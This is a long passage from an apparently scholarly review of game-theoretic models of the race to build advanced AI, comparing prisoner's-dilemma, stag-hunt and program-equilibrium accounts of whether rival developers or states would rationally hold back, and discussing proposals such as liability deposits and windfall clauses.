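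A government could accept a much larger c if it dreaded second place, because the left side of the inequality grows as B falls. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. How bad it would be to come second then matters as much as how dangerous the technology is, and Abraham and colleagues estimate neither. They also assume that both countries agree on all the numbers, and note that the game would change if latecomers could profit from the leader's work or if a racing country's accidents caused a public backlash that slowed it down.

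### Why a bigger catastrophe might not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, defends a stronger claim, that the race continues however large the catastrophe would be. Two players are close to being able to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first pays an investment cost, I. With probability π the AGI does what its developer intended and is worth V, of which the other player gets a share, S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The two payoffs are

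leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison between leading and following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), and this threshold does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), and let I = 10, π = 1/2, V = 60 and D = 100. The leader's expected payoff is 30 from the prize, minus 50 for the risk of catastrophe, minus 10 for I, or −30, while the follower's is −50. A developer therefore expects to lose by deploying, but to lose 20 more if its rival deploys instead. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −480 and −500, and the difference is still 20.

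With these numbers, a player prefers leading to following once V passes 20, but deployment is worth its own risks only when V passes 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. When D rises to 1,000, the region stretches from 20 to 1,020, so greater danger widens the range in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

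If a player trusts itself more than its rival, the risk of catastrophe does affect the comparison, by giving the player more reason to deploy first. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance. With D at 1,000, its expected loss is now 600 if it follows and still 480 if it leads, so its advantage from deploying first has grown from 20 to 120. Tan calls the increase a saviour premium. Two rivals can both reason this way, although they cannot both be right about whose AGI is safer.

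Tan concludes that a smaller disaster, often called a warning shot, would not stop the race by itself, because it would only make players raise their estimate of D. This seems hasty, because a warning shot could also lower their estimate of π, which does not cancel. If they thought AGI had only a 10 per cent chance of working as intended, leading would be better than following only if V were above 100. If V were 60, both would rather follow.

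To close the suicide region, Tan would change the payoffs so that they no longer match. One way is to make the leader alone liable for unsafe deployment. In the example, a liability of 100 would raise the deployment threshold from 20 to 120, where the leader's bet becomes worth taking if the liability is left out. Tan recommends a liability of 200, or 2D, because the catastrophe would hit both players and a leader normally counts only its own loss. The threshold would then be 220, where the two players together break even. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and nobody could collect after an extinction. He therefore proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Even a smaller deposit would raise the threshold somewhat.

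The other way is to share the prize. If the follower received about 45 per cent of V, the threshold would also rise to 220, and at an equal split nobody would have a reason to deploy first. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits from very successful AI. He thinks the two measures work best together, since a player who expects total dominance might consider even a large deposit worth paying.

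### If the rival might not deploy

The algebra is correct, but D cancels because leading is being compared with following, and following means that the rival deploys. It may also happen that nobody deploys. In Tan's example that outcome is worth 0, which is much better than −30 or −50, and D does not cancel when it is compared with either of them.

The choice therefore depends on the probability q that the rival will deploy if the player waits. The expected loss from waiting is q(1 − π)D, and a player in the example should deploy only if this is greater than the expected loss from leading.

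| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Deploy first | Rival deploys | Nobody deploys | Deploy only if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 0 | 60% |
| 1,000 | −480 | −500 | 0 | 96% |
| 10,000 | −4,980 | −5,000 | 0 | 99.6% |

The size of the catastrophe matters unless q is exactly 1. If a player has any doubt that the rival will deploy, a large enough catastrophe makes waiting the better choice. Two players would both wait, and be right to, if each expected the other to wait, but both would try to deploy first if each were certain that the other would deploy. The race in the suicide region is therefore a possible result of rational choice, but the payoffs do not make it inevitable.

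Tan states this assumption openly, explaining that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas his model starts with the race under way and treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed the rival to be far from deployment, a developer in the suicide region would go back to weighing the risks in the ordinary way. A nuclear war would harm both sides too, but Tan finds that a larger D does discourage a first strike there, because he assumes, unlike in his race model, that a state which waits survives.

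Vinge's argument is a reason to think that q is high. A developer only needs to be sure that some rival will go ahead, not which one. If five rivals each have an independent 20 per cent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent. That is high enough to make deploying first the better choice when D is 100, but far too low when D is 1,000. The case for an unstoppable race is therefore stronger among many developers than between two superpowers, and it weakens as the feared disaster gets worse.

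In a model that allows for waiting, the outcome depends on how dangerous the race is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed at every moment. Whenever the leader's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If they start level at the threshold and the danger is low relative to profits, no equilibrium in which they respond only to the current state of play keeps both at the safe pace forever. But at such low danger both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are in a deadlock rather than a dilemma. At intermediate danger both prefer the safe pace, and racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high danger it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed whatever happens.

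Racing is not the only equilibrium in any of these ranges where both firms would rather pace. At intermediate danger, they can still get stuck in a race they both dislike, because a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. At low danger, those harmed by the race may be outsiders, whose losses Fudenberg and Koh do not count.

### How fierce the competition is

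Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, asks how much risk competitors take when the prize is small compared with the possible loss. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest player's choice affects that risk, so a stricter player can loosen its restrictions to the loosest player's level and improve its chance of winning without adding danger. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they therefore all choose the same level, and the player who most wants to win determines which levels can last.

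If all the other players have dropped every restriction, one player's caution prevents nothing, so total recklessness is always an equilibrium. This is Tan's cancellation again. There may be safer equilibria too, and how safe they are depends on how decisive a small advantage is, which Polborn measures with a number, α. If one of two players has a technology 10 per cent stronger than the other's, that player wins 57 per cent of the time at α = 3 and 95 per cent at α = 30.

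In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to looseness, and the prize is worth only a tenth as much as the loss from a catastrophe. With two players, the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 7 per cent at α = 3 and about 42 per cent at α = 30. The players take the extra risk because a slight edge almost guarantees a win at the higher α, not because they value winning more.

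At α = 30, each player expects a payoff of about −0.39, which is worse than the 0 it would get by losing the contest in a safe world. Both would be better off if one dropped out, since the other would then win without taking any risk. Neither can bring this about in the model, because they choose at the same time and quitting would not change the rival's choice. If a player could withdraw first and visibly, it would have a good reason to do so.

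The models differ on whether more competitors increase the risk. In Polborn's example, going from two players to five lowers it from 42 to 32 per cent at α = 30, because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player however many others it kills. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who include Polborn, find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk that AGI ends in disaster rises. Armstrong and colleagues also usually find that more teams increase the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Predicting whether a merger of laboratories would make AI safer therefore requires knowing which of these models fits AI development.

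Competition may also slow developers down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that first-mover advantages can make firms deploy too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. But they also find that firms may wait too long because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons laboratories go too fast. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger it adds. In the main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The best common rule for all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. Gan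 attributes about 65 per cent of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the contest's share is 44 per cent.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the level of competition so that the laboratories would choose to race at that speed. The calculation therefore shows how much competition would produce such a race, and is not independent evidence that real laboratories are in one. When a single laboratory in the model adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the danger remains.

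## The view that shared danger makes restraint rational

In Abraham and colleagues' example, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once c, the shared harm from racing, exceeds 1.6, the amount a country gains from better odds when it races alone. The payoffs below use the same example, with c raised from 1 to 3.

| Stag hunt | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
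| **Country 1 races** | 4.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

A country now does better by holding back if its rival holds back (a payoff of 6 rather than 4.6), but it still does better by racing if its rival races (3 rather than 1.4). The game has become a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Let h be the probability that a country assigns to its rival holding back. A country that holds back gets 6h + 1.4(1 − h) on average, and one that races gets 4.6h + 3(1 − h), so holding back is better when h is above 1.6/3, or about 53 per cent. In general, the threshold in this model is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which falls as the danger grows. If c were 16, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

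Several writers think the real race looks more like this table than like a prisoner's dilemma. They accept the game theory, but argue that a developer is exposed to the danger from its own machine, so even a selfish developer who thought the machine dangerous enough would build it only because someone else might.

### Arms races and suicide races

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three games in which two players each own ten units of wealth and can build something at a cost of one unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. In the "suicide race", if either player builds, both lose everything. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything and otherwise leads back to the arms race. The table shows one player's average gain or loss.

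| | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Building is always the better choice in the arms race and never in the suicide race. In the safety-or-suicide race, the best move is to copy the other player, and holding back is the better choice only if a player is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will hold back too.

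The result depends heavily on the assumed 50 per cent chance of destruction. By the same arithmetic, the last game is a prisoner's dilemma if that chance is below 45 per cent and a stag hunt if it is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, a player should hold back even if the other builds. Grace made up the payoffs, and points out that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the price of the research. A larger loss would lower the 45 per cent boundary but leave the 90 per cent one unchanged, because a player whose rival builds is exposed to that loss whether or not they build too.

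Above the upper boundary, good information would achieve most of what a treaty would. Grace compares the situation to eating sand, which nearly everyone avoids because it is in almost nobody's interest.

Grace also built a rough spreadsheet model in which holding back can be the better choice even against a rival who is racing as fast as possible. In one case, AI that its makers have failed to align has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and a player who puts everything into safety gives up all chance of being first. Putting everything into safety is still the better choice, because half of that player's safety work carries over to the rival's system. In Tan's model of the race to deploy, by contrast, a player who waits cannot make the rival's system safer. Grace's result depends on how much safety work carries over, and Grace says that the models probably aren't very good and that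 plausible changes to the numbers can change which choice is better.

In a 2023 article for Time, Grace pictured a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person sees a reason to sprint even though it might break the ice, because Bob may sprint anyway and would do it less carefully. Without Bob, that reason disappears. Grace adds that the people who decide may not have the same payoffs as everyone else. Most of the public has little at stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the researchers and investors involved may care a lot.

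### How likely doom has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, works out the boundary between the two games. It responds in part to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence is not a model for AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and fear of retaliation then deters it from firing. If building an AGI and "firing" it are the same act, a state that waited has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50 per cent.

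The post's model needs no retaliation, because what deters a builder is its own machine. Let p be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Winning with a controlled system is worth W, doom is worth D, which is negative, and the outcome in which nobody builds is worth 0. A lone builder can expect

(1 − p)W + pD.

Building alone is worthwhile only if this is above 0, so p must be below W/(W + |D|). If p is higher, a player who expects the other to hold back should hold back as well.

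| How bad doom is, compared with how good winning is | Joint restraint is an equilibrium if p is above |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as bad | 90% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

Ash's figure of 50 per cent therefore holds only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. In the post, a conservative estimate is that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a plausible one is ninety-nine times.

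If the rival does build, racing is still better for any p below 1, because the risk of doom is then the same whether or not one races, as in Tan's cancellation. So above the threshold the game is a stag hunt.

The post assumes that the players are equally likely to build the system first, and that losing to a rival's controlled system is as bad as winning is good. Neither assumption affects the threshold, because a player deciding whether to build alone has no rival to lose to. In RAND's model, someone always comes second, so the threshold does depend on how much players fear coming second.

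Dread of losing still matters in the post's model because it raises how confident a player must be that the rival will hold back. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and p is 20 per cent, well above the threshold. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a player should hold back when at least 44 per cent sure that the rival will. If losing is as bad as doom, the player must be at least 80 per cent sure. Closer to the threshold, at a p of 11 per cent, even a player with the milder view of losing must be about 90 per cent sure.

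This is compatible with a concern raised by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher to whom the post also responds. He thinks a treaty would be unstable even between governments that took the danger seriously, because a government that fell a few months behind might never catch up. The same can be true in a stag hunt.

The result depends more on the assumption that only the winner's system matters. The post supposes that the first superintelligence, controlled or not, can stop any later one. Suppose instead that both systems go live and that each has its own independent chance p of causing doom. Joining a race then adds danger, and once p is above W/|D|, a player does better to hold back even if the rival builds. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 11 per cent. The stag hunt would cover only the range between 10 and 11 per cent, and above it restraint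 would be dominant. In the comments, the post's author accepts that such a harmony game is possible if a loser's system can also cause doom.

Another commenter questioned the ratio of D to W. Winning could mean using the resources of the reachable universe for one's own values, and fast progress might let an individual leader live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. A leader who counted only the years of his own life, and expected 30 more without superintelligence and 1,000 with it, would be risking 30 years to gain 970, so building alone would be worthwhile for him at any p below 97 per cent. The post's author replied that most people in government don't think about life extension, though the heads of laboratories might.

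The post argues that an agreement is feasible given what developers themselves believe, citing Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. That follows only if they also think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. The relevant probability is also the one a developer assigns to doom from its own system, which may be lower than the one it assigns to doom from AI in general.

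### States that want only to survive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. These people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to defeat even a nuclear power, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and argue that, if they hold, racing is extremely dangerous.

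A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the racing state's project before it is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then the racing state would have no one to race against. The racing state could try to keep the project secret, though the size of the data centres makes that difficult. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

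If AI would give its builder a decisive advantage, the builder is also more likely to lose control of it. If AI improved gradually, other states would keep up or step in, and nobody would gain such an advantage. Gaining one requires a sudden leap, which leaves very little time to work out how to control the result.

Katzke and Futerman also warn that the few people in charge of such a system would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This danger is a weaker reason to expect restraint, because the citizens would bear most of the harm and the officials who decide whether to race might gain the power.

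They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, and that even a mild preference for a world without superintelligence makes it one. In the LessWrong post's terms, a state that cares only about survival gets almost nothing from winning a race that no one else has entered, so W and the threshold are both close to 0. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what states want. A government that hoped to dominate the world, or to cure all disease, would have a larger W and could be in a prisoner's dilemma.

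Even a state that wants only to survive may build superintelligence. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to develop it and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The United States also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Waiting is therefore twice as likely as building to lead to the worst outcome, so the United States builds.

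By the same comparison, the United States should wait only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that China will not build. Katzke and Futerman say that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect, because the confidence needed falls as racing becomes more dangerous. They are right that it falls, but a 10 per cent danger still leaves little room for doubt. If the risk of war raised the total danger of building to 50 per cent, the United States would need to be only just over 50 per cent sure that China would not build.

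### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead of the other. Each state can race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses makes its system safe but loses speed. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W now stands for the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. Someone eventually wins even if both pause, so pausing only delays the technology.

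The model produces four "worlds", depending on which pairs of choices are stable. The ranges of C below follow from the paper's formulas when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about the technology. In the last column, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| World | Stable outcome | Level rivals | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
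| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

For evenly matched rivals, then, joint restraint is possible once a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The LessWrong post's formula would require a ratio of about 5.7 at the same 15 per cent risk. The thresholds differ mainly because a state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still win safely later, whereas joint restraint in the post means that nobody ever gets the prize.

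A clear lead has mixed effects. The leader is likely to win anyway and gains little by cutting corners, so it pauses whenever C is above 1.4, whatever the laggard does. This removes the problem of trust, and both states pause if C is above 3.6. Evenly matched rivals are certain to pause only if C is above 8.9.

When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, however, the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution by racing. It has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 per cent chance if it races while the leader pauses. With C at 2, racing is worth 0.21 to the laggard, even after counting the risk of catastrophe, and pausing is worth 0.12. The leader would like the laggard to stop, but still does better by pausing than by racing too.

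Subversion is not an unwanted outcome in the strict sense, because the laggard prefers it to a joint pause. Reassurance wouldn't persuade the laggard to pause, since it already knows that the leader is holding back, but a share of the prize might. With C at 2, the laggard would prefer to pause if losing safely were worth just over a third as much as winning.

A smaller winner's advantage (W) also makes joint restraint easier for evenly matched rivals. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, joint restraint becomes possible at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6, and certain at 5.9 instead of 8.9. More uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because speeding up then improves a rival's odds of winning by less.

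Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. These show growing concern, but nobody has measured that concern on the scale of C. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, they say that states have not necessarily crossed the threshold, and that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain from racing. That inference is also uncertain, because evenly matched rivals who distrusted each other would invest in the same way in the Trust world.

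### Why both sides may still race

Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could trust each other simply by showing that they are rational, since a rational state would have no reason to break an agreement. But in a stag hunt, a state can know that its rival is rational without knowing what the rival expects, so both can reason correctly and still reach the outcome they both like less.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with two firms, one slightly ahead, at a level of danger where racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader keeps to the safe pace while the follower races to catch up. If both firms then keep to the safe pace, the leader does better by slowing down than by racing from the start. If the follower would keep racing even after catching up, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow by slowing down until the follower catches up, and 0.3448 by racing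 from the start. Whether slowing down is more profitable therefore depends on what the leader expects to happen once the firms are level. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar dependence among firms that decide when to stop altogether. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety and greater patience both make restraint easier to sustain. But when the danger rises in proportion to how far capability exceeds safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop capability.

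The fact that developers are racing doesn't show which game they are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers.

Both sides also have to believe that the danger is large. If one country in RAND's model believes that c is 1 and the other believes that it is 3, the first will race whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it will race too, although it would have held back if its rival had also believed that c was 3.

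## The view that fully rational agents would not end up there

In both positions so far, whether rational developers race depends on the payoffs. Some philosophers and economists hold instead that fully rational agents would cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, or would make a deal to escape it. If they are right, a race that nobody wants is a sign that somebody reasoned badly or that something prevented a deal.

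### Reasoning alike

The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a game he set twenty friends. Each had to reply with a C, for cooperate, or a D, for defect, without consulting anyone. That letter counted as the friend's move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. If a defector was paired with a cooperator, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each player would make $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

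Hofstadter hoped that they would all cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone settles what to do, everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren working separately will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13. All the players face the same problem, so they will either all cooperate and make $57 each or all defect and make $19 each, and anyone would rather have $57. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and can count on one another to do so. Choosing at random wouldn't improve on cooperation. If two players both cooperate with probability p, each can expect 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest when p is 1.

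Fourteen of the friends defected and made $43 each. The six who cooperated made $15 each, some for reasons unrelated to superrationality. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal. Scott Buresh, who defected, came close to Hofstadter's argument. He assumed that the others thought as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then treated that number as fixed and worked out that he would make more by defecting, which would have been true for any number.

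The main dispute is over whether Buresh made a mistake. The philosopher David Lewis had already defended that kind of calculation in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). In his version of the game, each of two prisoners may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, except that the million depends on whether someone has predicted that the player will leave the $1,000. A partner who thinks like the player serves as such a prediction. Some people would leave the $1,000, because those who leave it will probably find that their partners have left theirs too. Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners were, because he cannot affect his partner's choice and taking it makes him $1,000 richer whether or not he receives the million.

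Philosophers call this position causal decision theory, on which an agent should judge each option by its effects. On the rival view, evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an option by how well things are likely to turn out for someone who takes it. Hofstadter denied that his argument involved any magic. People who correct their answer from 49 to 39 change only their own idea of what other people's envelopes contain, not the answers already sealed inside. Lewis could agree with this and still defect, because expecting better answers from other people doesn't improve the answers they have already given.

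Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating only if the players are sufficiently alike. Let k be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whether you cooperate or defect. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating gives 3k on average and defecting gives k + 5(1 − k), so cooperating is better when k is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In the two-country example built on RAND's model, where joint restraint is worth 6 to each country and a joint race 5, the threshold is 76 per cent. In Lewis's game it is only 50.05 per cent, because the million is so much larger than the thousand gained by defecting.

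Hofstadter's friends fell short of all these figures. Each cooperator made the same choice as 5 of the other 19 players, and each defector made the same choice as 13 of them. The average of the two rates is 47 per cent, about what one would expect if the choices were unrelated.

Very clever players may have a further problem. The mathematician Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each sit alone with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. This is a stag hunt with twenty hunters. A player who thinks the others will decide independently should refrain only if each is at least 89 per cent likely to refrain.

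Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation. But a player who suspects that one of the others might waver is already wavering a little. If that player is typical, all twenty are wavering, which is a much better reason to push the button. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that sharp logicians would be more prone to it than slower people. So the similarity that is supposed to make superrational players cooperate can also make them all panic.

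Superrationality answers the original claim only for players who know they are near-copies of one another and who reject Lewis's view. Rival developers seldom meet both conditions. A laboratory that is six months ahead faces a different problem from one that is six months behind, so the same reasoning could lead them to different answers. Hofstadter thought the belief systems of the United States and the Soviet Union were nearly interchangeable. But he also thought neither side could see this symmetry, and the argument applies only if both sides see it.

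### Becoming someone who keeps bargains

In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), the philosopher David Gauthier defends cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma without assuming that the players think alike. In 1967 he had written that it seemed worse than paradoxical to suppose that considerations of advantage could justify accepting a real disadvantage, but by 1983 he thought they could.

Gauthier's argument moves the choice from what to do to what kind of person to be. An egoist, in his sense, always does what best serves their own aims, given what others are likely to do. A conditional cooperator cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If people can see which kind they are dealing with, nobody will cooperate with egoists, but conditional cooperators will cooperate with one another. An egoist who could choose a character would therefore become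 a conditional cooperator, because that would best serve the egoist's own aims.

In his later book, *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier named the disposition constrained maximisation. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the book's main argument is that it is rational to acquire the disposition, because people who have it do best in dealing with others who have it, and that it is then rational to act on it.

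Gauthier accepted that the benefit depends on how well people can recognise one another's dispositions, and on how many conditional cooperators there are. A simple model shows how much. Suppose that a share r of the population are conditional cooperators and the rest always defect, and that people meet in random pairs and play once for Hofstadter's payoffs. Two conditional cooperators recognise each other with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A defector fools a conditional cooperator with probability q. On average, a conditional cooperator makes 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q and a defector makes 1 + 4rq. The conditional cooperator does better if

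p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they must recognise one another more than 2.5 times as often as defectors fool them. The table shows what each type earns when conditional cooperators recognise one another 80 per cent of the time (p) and defectors fool them 20 per cent of the time (q).

| Share of conditional cooperators | A conditional cooperator makes | A defector makes |
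|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.98 | $1.08 |
| 20% | $1.16 | $1.16 |
| 50% | $1.70 | $1.40 |
| 90% | $2.42 | $1.72 |

If defectors succeeded 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, conditional cooperators would do worse than defectors as long as any defectors remained.

When fewer than a fifth of the population are conditional cooperators, defectors do better. Choosing a disposition is therefore also a stag hunt, and one of its equilibria is a population in which everyone always defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning can apply only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, nobody can take r, the proportion of conditional cooperators, as given.

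Egoists could also pretend to be cooperators. Gauthier replied that other people may be too good at detecting pretence, or that keeping it up may be too hard, so the best way to benefit from cooperation may be to become a genuine cooperator. This is plausible for friends and colleagues. According to *Morals by Convention*, established social conventions help people know one another's dispositions, which suggests that recognition is easier within a profession than between hostile states. A government's disposition can also change with one election, and a firm's with a new chief executive.

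The economist Ken Binmore raised a more basic objection in *Playing Fair* (1994), calling this kind of reasoning the transparent disposition fallacy. Players in the prisoner's dilemma choose only whether to cooperate or defect, whereas Gauthier's players can first commit themselves to a disposition that others can see. Binmore argued that people with these abilities would be playing a different game, and that although cooperation may well be rational in that game, this does not make it rational in the prisoner's dilemma. If his objection holds, Gauthier's argument is still useful advice for anyone who can become trustworthy and prove it, but it does not refute the original claim.

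### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a game in which commitment and transparency are exact. Each player submits a computer program that chooses for them, and each program can read the other's text. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both cooperate and each earns $3 with Hofstadter's payoffs. If one player submits anything else, even a program that always cooperates, the texts don't match and the other program defects. The player who switched earns at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate, even though they are selfish and meet only once.

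A player who submits a different program causes the other program to act differently, so causal and evidential decision theorists would give the same advice. Lewis would therefore have no reason to object to this kind of cooperation, although it may look like superrationality because each program cooperates only with its own copy.

In any game, each player can get some minimum amount even if all the others try to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. Tennenholtz also proved that any combination of strategies that gives every player at least this minimum is an equilibrium for some set of programs. Each program plays its part if the others match it, and joins in punishing any single player who submits something different. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get at least $1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation meets the condition. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because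 a player whose rival has submitted a program that always defects cannot do better than submit the same one. Players who can read each other's programs can therefore cooperate, but they may also both defect.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe Tennenholtz's equilibria as very brittle, because two programs that do the same thing will defect against each other if one has an extra space in its text. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run the other player's program to find out what it does, so these programs respond the same way to any two programs that behave alike.

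Two such programs could go on simulating each other for ever. One remedy is for each program to cooperate without running a simulation 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise to simulate the other and copy its move. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without running another, and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. A player who submitted a program that always defects would make only $1.20 on average against one of these programs, but could have made $3 by submitting the same program as the rival.

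Cooper and colleagues suggest that these games can represent AI agents or institutions that are transparent to each other. People have long used conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a legal contract, in which each side commits on condition that the other does. Another example is sellers who all promise to match their competitors' prices. None of them can then win customers by undercutting the rest, so they can all charge what a monopolist would. As with Olson's cartels, the cooperation comes at the customers' expense.

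In Tennenholtz's game, neither player can rewrite a program once the other has read it. A laboratory, however, can publish a promise to hold back as long as its rivals do, and its board can drop the promise after the rivals have relied on it. Developers need another way to make their promises binding, such as a contract that a court will enforce.

### Bargains and markets

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase considered what people would do about harm if they could easily make such contracts. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) gives the example of a paper firm that puts its waste into a river without paying for it. This harms kayakers, anglers and people who need the water treated, although they neither make the paper nor buy it.

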